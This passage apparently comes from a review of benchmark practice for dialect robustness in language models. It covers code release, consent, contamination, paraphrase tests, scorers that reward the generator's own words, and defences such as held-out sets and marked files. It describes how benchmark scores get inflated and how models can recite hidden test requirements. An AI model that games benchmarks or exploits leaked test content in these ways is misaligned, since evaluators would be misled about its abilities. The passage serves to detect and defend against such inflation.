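One objection to releasing code is the work of maintaining it. Code needs repairs when packages and models change, and von Laszewski and colleagues list heavy resource demands and a lack of expertise among the main barriers to benchmarking. A linguist who has collected 500 questions from dialect speakers may not have a programmer to answer users' complaints for years. But code can be published without being maintained. A dated copy with a note that nobody will update it lets readers look up how the program treated "a hundred dollars", even after it stops running. The objection is stronger against rules that require code to remain executable. NeurIPS checks that code is executable at submission and expects long-term hosting only for datasets.

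Code can also compromise anonymous review by revealing its authors through user names, folder names or the history of changes. A team that extends its own earlier generator is especially easy to recognise. NeurIPS and ACL both accept anonymised copies of code, and NeurIPS asks only for a best effort when a benchmark builds on existing code. ACL also bans links to file-hosting services that track downloads, because the tracking might reveal something about the reviewers. Anonymity matters only until the decision on the paper, so it justifies removing names from the code or delaying its full release, but not withholding it permanently.

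Consent is a more serious matter, because a speaker who agrees to rewrite questions for a study has not necessarily agreed to let companies train commercial models on the result, and the team cannot withdraw a text once others have downloaded it. ACL's checklist covers whether the people who supplied the data consented, whether their instructions explained how the team would use it, and how the team recruited and paid them. For a dialect benchmark, the explanation should cover publication, the licence and the likelihood that the texts will end up in training data. The team has to explain this and obtain consent before the writing begins, because it may be impossible to trace every speaker afterwards.

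In small communities, removing names may not make the speakers anonymous. If a team recruited writers on Tristan da Cunha, which has a few hundred inhabitants, and published their ages and occupations, neighbours could probably work out who wrote what. Details about the writers help readers judge a benchmark, but a summary of the whole group is safer than a profile of each writer.

A community may also want to decide who uses its language data and for what purpose. The NeurIPS exception for controlled access does not easily allow this, because the application process must be open to a large section of the public, give rapid access and be guaranteed to last for many years. A council of speakers that considered each request on its merits would probably fail the first two conditions. ACL's policy is more flexible because it allows authors to withhold data if they justify the decision.

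However, consent is mainly a reason to restrict texts, and evaluation code usually contains none of the speakers' sentences. A team can keep the questions private and still publish the prompt template, the extraction rules and the scorer. The exception is code that includes material taken from the speakers, such as a word list or worked examples in a prompt. Han solved this by publishing the script that extracts the lexicon but not the lexicon itself.

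The last objection is that public code can create false confidence. Re-running a faulty program reproduces its errors, and the matching results may look like confirmation. A badge or a reviewer's note that the code runs doesn't show that it measures robustness. A second program written from the benchmark's description would be a better check, and requiring code with every release might discourage people from writing one.

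The danger is real, but secrecy would not reduce it, because the same error would still affect the score and outsiders would be less likely to find it. Public materials have already helped people find such errors, as in the Harvard team's audit of *Trans-EnV*. Preparing a release can also make authors more careful. Han's earlier experiments suggested that artificial dialects differ from one another more sharply than real ones do, but Han could not reproduce those figures from the benchmark's records with the released scoring code, so the paper leaves them out of its results.

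A team can make the code more informative by publishing a small set of replies that people have scored by hand. For John's school trip, the set might contain three replies marked correct ("The answer is $100", "He a hundred dollars short" and "John still short $100, 'cause he only got $50") and two marked wrong ("The answer is $250" and "He need $100 for the trip but he short $250"). Anyone can then run the scorer on these five replies and check whether its marks match the human ones. If it marks the second reply wrong or the last one correct, the fault is in the code, and re-running the full benchmark would not have revealed it.

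## When a benchmark becomes a target

A small set of hand-scored replies catches honest mistakes in a scorer. But once a benchmark affects which models people buy or praise, developers have a reason to raise their scores, and a higher score may not mean a better model. This is an example of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

The robustness gap is easy to narrow without improving the model, because it can also shrink when accuracy on the source items falls. *DiaLLM* trained three open models further on varieties of English. After two stages of this training, Gemma-3-4B's score fell from 62.8% to 50.8% on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, and from 52.8% to 43.7% on VALUE, which puts those tasks into AAVE. The gap narrowed from 10.0 to 7.1 points even though the model did worse on both.

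Accuracy on the variants can also rise without a matching rise in ability. This happens in four main ways:

- Test questions end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination.
- Developers train a model on text from the same generator that wrote the variants.
- The scorer rewards the word forms that the generator inserts, which is called metric–construction coupling.
- Developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score.

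The first three can happen without anyone cheating. For instance, a program that collects web pages for training can pick up a test file by accident.

### Test questions in the training data

The most direct evidence of contamination comes from models that write out test questions and their answers. In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examined four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing after answering. A different question from the same test counted as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, without paraphrasing, together with any options or context and the reference answer.

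| Base model | GSM8K questions leaked | HumanEval problems leaked | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.8% | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 5.1% | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 4.4% | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 80.1% | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

After answering one HumanEval problem, ERNIE-5.5-Flash wrote out the next four in their original order and reproduced the misspelling "examble". This would be hard to explain unless the training data included the test file or a copy of it.

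The last column is harder to interpret. Marking the leaked items wrong lowers ERNIE-5.5-Flash's GSM8K score from 91.2% to 17.2%, but the model might have solved many of them anyway. The published figures imply that it answered about 92% of the leaked questions correctly and about 86% of the others. The 86% may be inflated too, because a model can train on a question without reciting it later. The model's true ability is therefore unknown, but it is probably much higher than 17.2%.

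A match doesn't always indicate a leak. All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, but its questions come in pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model that has seen one sentence can often produce the other.

Developers who have access to the training data can search it for long runs of words from the test. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found 175 of its 450 logic questions (38.9%) in the training data this way. The questions and the training data came from the same pool of problems, which the team had assumed it was using only for testing. Removing the leaked questions changed models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points, so the leak had also distorted the comparison between models.

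Such a search finds only matching wording. Earlier work cited in *Excess Separability* (2026) found that these searches miss paraphrased test questions, which still inflate scores. A search for the AAVE version of John's problem would probably miss the standard version, so a team has to search for both the source items and the variants.

### Paraphrase as a test for memorisation

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, so they look for signs of memorisation in its answers. A model that has memorised a question's wording should do worse on a paraphrase. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested two 7-billion-parameter models on original and paraphrased questions from ARC, a test of school science. Accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower on the paraphrases, which the paper presents as a possible sign of memorisation. It did not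 look for the questions in the training data.

This is the same experiment that a robustness benchmark runs, so the same drop could mean that the model is fragile or that the paraphrases are faulty. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, separate the possible causes as follows:

gap on public questions = effect of earlier exposure + gap that rewording would cause anyway

Rewording a benchmark's questions can lower scores substantially even if a model has not seen the originals. In one study, models without known exposure to HellaSwag still scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases. Researchers can estimate this effect by writing new questions that have never been public, rewording them in the same way and measuring the drop in scores. Subtracting that drop from the drop on public questions leaves the effect of exposure, provided that rewording affects both sets about equally. Because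 this assumption is uncertain, researchers can also show how the conclusion changes if the effect of rewording differs between the two sets by a given amount.

In July 2026, Faghih and colleagues raised a related objection to inferring contamination from a drop in score alone, based on their paraphrase study. Judged by its most frequent result across all wordings of each GSM8K question, GPT-4.1 lost about 17 questions that it had got right in the original wording and gained 13 that it had got wrong. Memorising the original wording cannot explain the 13 gains, although the model could still have memorised some of the 17 questions it lost.

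Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, also found that paraphrasing can lower or raise accuracy. When they paraphrased 100 MMLU questions, accuracy fell by 6.0 to 13.6 points for four models but rose by 8.9 points for GPT-4o and 4.1 for DeepSeek-R1. With so few questions, several of these changes could be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1's result is also doubtful because its accuracy on the original questions was 29.2%, barely above guessing, and it never gave the exact word when asked to fill in a missing one, although the other models did so for at least half of the questions. The paper attributes this to an unusual kind of memorisation, but a simpler explanation seems to be that the scoring program could not parse the model's replies.

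The absence of a drop in accuracy doesn't show that a model is uncontaminated either. Opoku and Banahene tested this by deliberately contaminating four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 1,000 records that included 100 GSM8K questions in their original wording, and kept another 100 questions out of the training data. They measured the effect of the leak as the change in accuracy on the leaked questions minus the change on the others, averaged over four training runs per model.

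Leaking a question raised accuracy by 25 points on the original wording and by 19 points on paraphrases that the models had never seen. A paraphrase test measures only the difference between these gains, about 6 points, so it would miss an estimated 76% of the effect (95% interval 50% to 113%). For one model, StableLM-2-1.6B, the leak raised accuracy more on the paraphrases (21 points) than on the original wording (18 points), so the difference would have had the wrong sign.

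The usual test also failed to detect another deliberate leak, this time of ARC. StableLM's accuracy rose by 49 points on the original questions and 51 on reworded ones, because the model had memorised the text of the right option and the rewording left the answer options unchanged. When the options were reworded too, the gain fell to 24 points. Navarro Carranza left the options unchanged, as did Lunardi and colleagues in their study of 34 models, so neither study could have detected a leak of this kind.

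These models were small and the leaks were concentrated, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a large model whose training data contained a question once among trillions of words. But the direction of the effect matters for robustness benchmarks because contamination can raise accuracy on both the source items and the variants, which may make a contaminated model look robust.

### When the scorer rewards the generator's words

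A score can also be inflated without any question leaking. Hyojung Han, who built KoDialectBench from Korean conversations that nobody may redistribute, wanted to know how far program-generated dialect could replace real dialect as training data. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* describes the experiment. Han trained copies of one model, Qwen3.8-27B, on either real or synthetic dialect, and compared them with the untrained original:

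recovery = (score with synthetic data − original score) / (score with real data − original score)

A recovery of 0% means that the synthetic data did not help, and 100% means that it helped as much as real data. For example, on translating dialect into standard Korean, the original model scored 50.69, the model trained on real data scored 80.14, and the model trained on the largest synthetic set scored 69.45. The synthetic data raised the score by 18.76 points and the real data raised it by 29.45, so recovery was 63.7%.

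For writing in dialect, Han used two scores based on a list of regional word forms, called markers. Dialectness measures how much of a text consists of known markers, and region match checks whether those markers belong to the requested region. The same synthetic data recovered 92.3% on dialectness and 119.3% on region match. The region match figure would mean that synthetic dialect was better training material than real dialect.

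Han therefore compared the scorer's list with the forms that the generator could insert. In all five regions, the generator could produce every marker on the list, including all 12,790 for the island of Jeju. A model could score well just by repeating the words it had been trained on. When Han instead measured how closely the model's sentences resembled those of dialect speakers, recovery was 72.4%.

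To test this explanation, Han removed 20% of the markers from the generator, produced new training data and trained another model. Both models in the comparison trained on 8,600 synthetic examples. The two marker scores below cover only the removed markers.

| Measure | Recovery, generator with all markers | Recovery, generator without 20% of markers |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectness | 91.8% | 8.1% |
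| Region match | 101.9% | 25.6% |
| Translation into standard Korean | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| Identifying the region | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| Similarity to speakers' dialect sentences | 67.9% | 70.2% |

The model had learned particular words and rarely used dialect words missing from its training. Its understanding of dialect did not get worse, and its writing did not become less like that of real speakers. The rises in the last three rows are no larger than the differences between two runs of the same training recipe.

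Han also defined a statistic for the overlap, metric–construction coverage:

coverage = number of scored forms that the generator can insert / number of scored forms

If a scorer counts 1,000 forms and the generator can insert 750 of them, coverage is 0.75. Han tested 200 random scorer lists at each level of coverage, keeping the models and their replies fixed. Median dialectness recovery was −54.8% at a coverage of 0, 32.8% at 0.5 and 84.8% at 1. Depending on the list, the same replies could score worse than the untrained model's or nearly as well as those of the model trained on real data.

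The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the main comparison rests on one training run for each condition, and the two synthetic training sets shared only 66.2% of their source sentences. A second, separately sampled set without the withheld markers gave a similar dialectness recovery of 8.4%, which makes an accident less likely. The separation was slightly imperfect because 2.78% of the training sentences still triggered the scorer through a word ending, but this would more likely raise the score than lower it. At a coverage of 0, real data improved the score so little that the recovery ratio became unstable, ranging from −191% to 9.5% depending on the list. Han tested only one base model and had no speakers judge the writing. Similarity to a single reference sentence is an imperfect substitute for speakers' judgments because it penalises other correct ways of saying the same thing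 in dialect.

A benchmark risks becoming a target when it grades how dialectal a reply is, or counts the reply's grammatical features using the same atlas that supplied the generator's rules. A benchmark that marks John's problem correct when the answer is $100 avoids this risk, because the generator changes the question and the scorer checks only the amount.

### Practice or improvement

Training on synthetic variation can make a model more robust, so it is not necessarily a way of gaming the benchmark. Suppose a developer puts 100,000 arithmetic problems through *Trans-EnV* and trains a model on the results. The model may get better at reading English with missing plurals and prepositions. It may also learn to undo the generator's mistakes, such as by recognising that "Joe has twice many car Robert" was once a comparison. Both would raise the benchmark score, but only the first would help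 real learners. To tell them apart, the developer needs to test the model on text that the generator did not write.

The training experiment by Srivastava and Chiang is a test of this kind, because its German, Italian and Arabic dialect data already existed. Across nine tasks and five training methods, dialect scores rose in 43 of 45 comparisons with the untrained model, by 3.0 points on average. However, nine of these comparisons used extra training on ordinary, unaltered text. Training on unaltered text raised scores by 2.8 points on average, and training on text with random spelling errors raised them by 4.3, so about two thirds of the apparent benefit of the errors came from extra training in the language.

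The other third still looks like real improvement. Random errors don't imitate any dialect, so the model could not have learned the patterns of a generator that also produced the test. It did better with misspelled text than with clean text on seven of the nine tasks. These were recognition tasks, such as finding names in a text, and the results do not extend to writing in dialect.

Han's results fit the same pattern. Training on synthetic Korean dialect raised the model's score for translating real dialect sentences, which the generator had not written, from 50.7 to about 70. The same training therefore improved the model's understanding of dialect and inflated the marker scores for its dialect writing.

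In English too, a model's ability to understand a dialect can differ from its ability to produce it. *DiaLLM* used *Multi-VALUE* to convert training replies into Australian, Indian and Northern British English. It then adjusted the models further with several methods, two of which rewarded dialect features directly. A classifier's estimate of how many features a reply contained made up 80% of the reward, and the rest was for preserving the meaning. Both *Multi-VALUE* and the classifier took their features from eWAVE, so the training text and the reward shared a source.

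The method that optimised hardest for the reward did not produce the replies that people or language models judged most dialectal. A separate linguistic analysis found that its replies had the fewest recognisable dialect markers in all three model families. The human judgements are weak evidence on their own because they covered one model, with two speakers per dialect, but the linguistic analysis supports them.

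Tests of understanding would not have revealed the problem. When the training had no target dialect, Qwen3-8B scored 65.6% on VALUE before the final stage and between 64.8% and 66.2% after it, depending on the method, even though this stage visibly changed how the models wrote. A good score for understanding AAVE is therefore not evidence that a model writes any dialect well.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses the word "benchmaxxing" for training towards a benchmark without using its test questions. Its evidence comes from 89 programming tasks with slightly changed requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the changed versions, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The models may have adapted too closely to the familiar tasks, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. Making the same changes to tasks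 that no developer had seen would help to separate these explanations, as in Opoku and Banahene's comparison with private questions.

### Publishing the best of many versions

A developer can also inflate a score without special training, by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best result. Suppose that 27 versions would each answer 80% of all possible dialect questions correctly. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of each score is about 1.3 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 27 scores will on average be about 82.5%, two standard errors above the true value. This 2.5-point gain from luck is roughly the size of o1's whole gap on ReDial. Versions of one model usually fail many of the same questions, so the real gain would be smaller.

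*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous replies. It found that Meta had tested 27 private model versions there before releasing Llama 4. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open models had together received about 30%. The site's operators replied that they invite all developers to submit models, and that a developer who chooses to run more tests is not treating others unfairly.

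Equal access would address the complaint about fairness between developers, but the best of many noisy scores would still be too high on average. A developer can avoid this bias by choosing a version on one set of questions and publishing its score on another. If that is impossible, the developer can at least state how many versions it tested.

### What the defences cost

Most defences against these problems keep something from the public, and whatever outsiders can't see, they can't check.

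| Defence | What it does | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out set | Keeps some questions away from developers | They cannot read or audit those questions, or run them on another model |
| Fresh variants | Replace wording that models may have memorised | Scores from different versions are not directly comparable |
| Encrypted files | Stop web crawlers from collecting readable questions | Very little, since users only have to decrypt the file |
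| Marked files | Reveal later that a model trained on the file | Very little |
| Rules withheld from the public generator | Stop models from practising every form that the scorer counts | They cannot reproduce or check the withheld part |

*Humanity's First Exam* publishes 112 of its 544 prompts and keeps the other 432 private as a held-out set. To choose the public prompts, Kelly and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate each prompt's difficulty and how well it separated strong models from weak ones. They grouped the original prompts by category and difficulty, selected the 20% of each group that best separated models, and added the three variants of each selected prompt. Scores on the public prompts correlate closely with scores on the full set (0.97), partly because the full set includes the public prompts.

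They also kept each family of prompts together. This matters for a dialect benchmark because holding back the AAVE version of a question would protect very little if the standard version were public. In Opoku and Banahene's experiment, about three quarters of the benefit of a leaked question carried over to wordings the models had never seen. By the same reasoning, keeping dialect variants of GSM8K secret is a weak defence, since the original questions and answers have been public for years. A team that wants a real held-out set has to write new source items as well.

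When questions are private, readers must trust whoever holds them. Nobody outside could compare private variants with their originals, as the Harvard team did with *Trans-EnV*. A benchmark's team can reduce this problem by letting an independent group inspect the private part and by publishing a cryptographic hash of it, so that anyone can later confirm that the questions did not change. The team can release the old questions when it replaces them.

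Fresh variants require less secrecy but also protect less. Opoku and Banahene cite a study that tested twenty ways of updating a benchmark on five test sets. None of the methods that preserved the questions' meaning made them significantly more resistant to contamination on all five. Writing new questions works better. Opoku and Banahene also cite GSM1k, a set of newly written problems in the style of GSM8K, on which some families of models scored up to 8% lower than on GSM8K while others scored about the same. When a team replaces questions, it should keep the old version available and test some older models on both versions, so that readers can tell whether a lower score reflects the model or the new questions.

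Encryption can prevent accidental training on a test set, but not cheating. A team can publish the test as an encrypted file with the password beside it, so that an ordinary crawler can't read the questions but anyone who wants to use or train on them can. The protection ends once someone posts the decrypted questions elsewhere.

A marked test file helps outsiders detect whether a model has trained on it. For instance, a team could add ten nonsense questions with four options each and choose the "correct" answers at random. A model that had never seen the file would match all ten with a probability of (1/4)¹⁰, about one in a million. The order of the questions can also serve as a mark, because a model that trained on the file may assign a higher probability to the original order than to a shuffled one. *Excess Separability* points out that the order test misses questions that reached the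 training data one at a time or as paraphrases.

Withholding rules from the generator suits benchmarks that grade dialect writing. A team could publish a generator with 80% of its word list and use the rest only for scoring, as Han did in the experiment. To keep the two parts separate, Han had to close two leaks, one through a public dictionary and one through markers that the rules for other regions could still produce. Outsiders would have to trust the secret list until the team released it.

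### Does publishing code add to the risk?

The evidence on this is indirect, and the answer depends on what the code contains. Evaluation code can usually keep the questions and answers in a separate file, so a model trained on the code for John's problem would learn the expected format but nothing about the school trip.

Knowing the answer format a scorer uses can still help a developer who has the questions. In Opoku and Banahene's first attempt to contaminate a model with ARC questions, the training records ended with a letter, as in "Answer: A", but their scorer ignored letters and compared the probabilities of the options' texts. The leak lowered accuracy on the leaked questions by 22 points relative to the others. When they replaced the letter with the text of the correct option, the leak raised accuracy by 49 points.

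This is a weak reason to hide a scorer, though, because there are only a few common answer formats and a developer could try them all. Secrecy would mainly harm honest users, whose models would lose marks for correct answers in an unexpected form. Publishing the format gives every developer the same chance to meet it.

Some evaluation code contains the answers, and a team should treat that code like test items. In Terminal-Bench, programs check an agent's work against requirements the agent is not shown. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying any vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro named all four ranges that the hidden test checks. While solving tasks normally, it appeared to state hidden requirements in 9 of 63, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. These counts are approximate because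 an automatic judge made them, but they suggest that the contents of test programs had reached the model's training data. A dialect benchmark runs the same risk if its scorer includes a list of accepted answers or a secret word list.

A generator is riskier to release than a simple scorer because it can produce unlimited practice material. It can also reveal a held-out set. If the source items are public, anyone with a rule-based generator, the right software versions and the random seed can recreate the "private" variants. A team that wants to publish such a generator has to keep either the seed or the source items secret. Keeping new source items secret is safer, because a secret seed hides only the wording.

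Developers could still practise for a benchmark if its generator were hidden, because they can already use eWAVE, *Multi-VALUE* or a language model to make similar text. Some of that practice would improve their models. Hiding the generator would also prevent outsiders from tracing a damaged question to the step that damaged it. For a benchmark that scores answers such as $100, it is usually better to publish the generator and the evaluation code, and to keep a separate set of new questions private. A benchmark that scores dialect writing also needs a measure that the generator cannot satisfy by inserting words from its own list, such as the judgement of people who speak the dialect.
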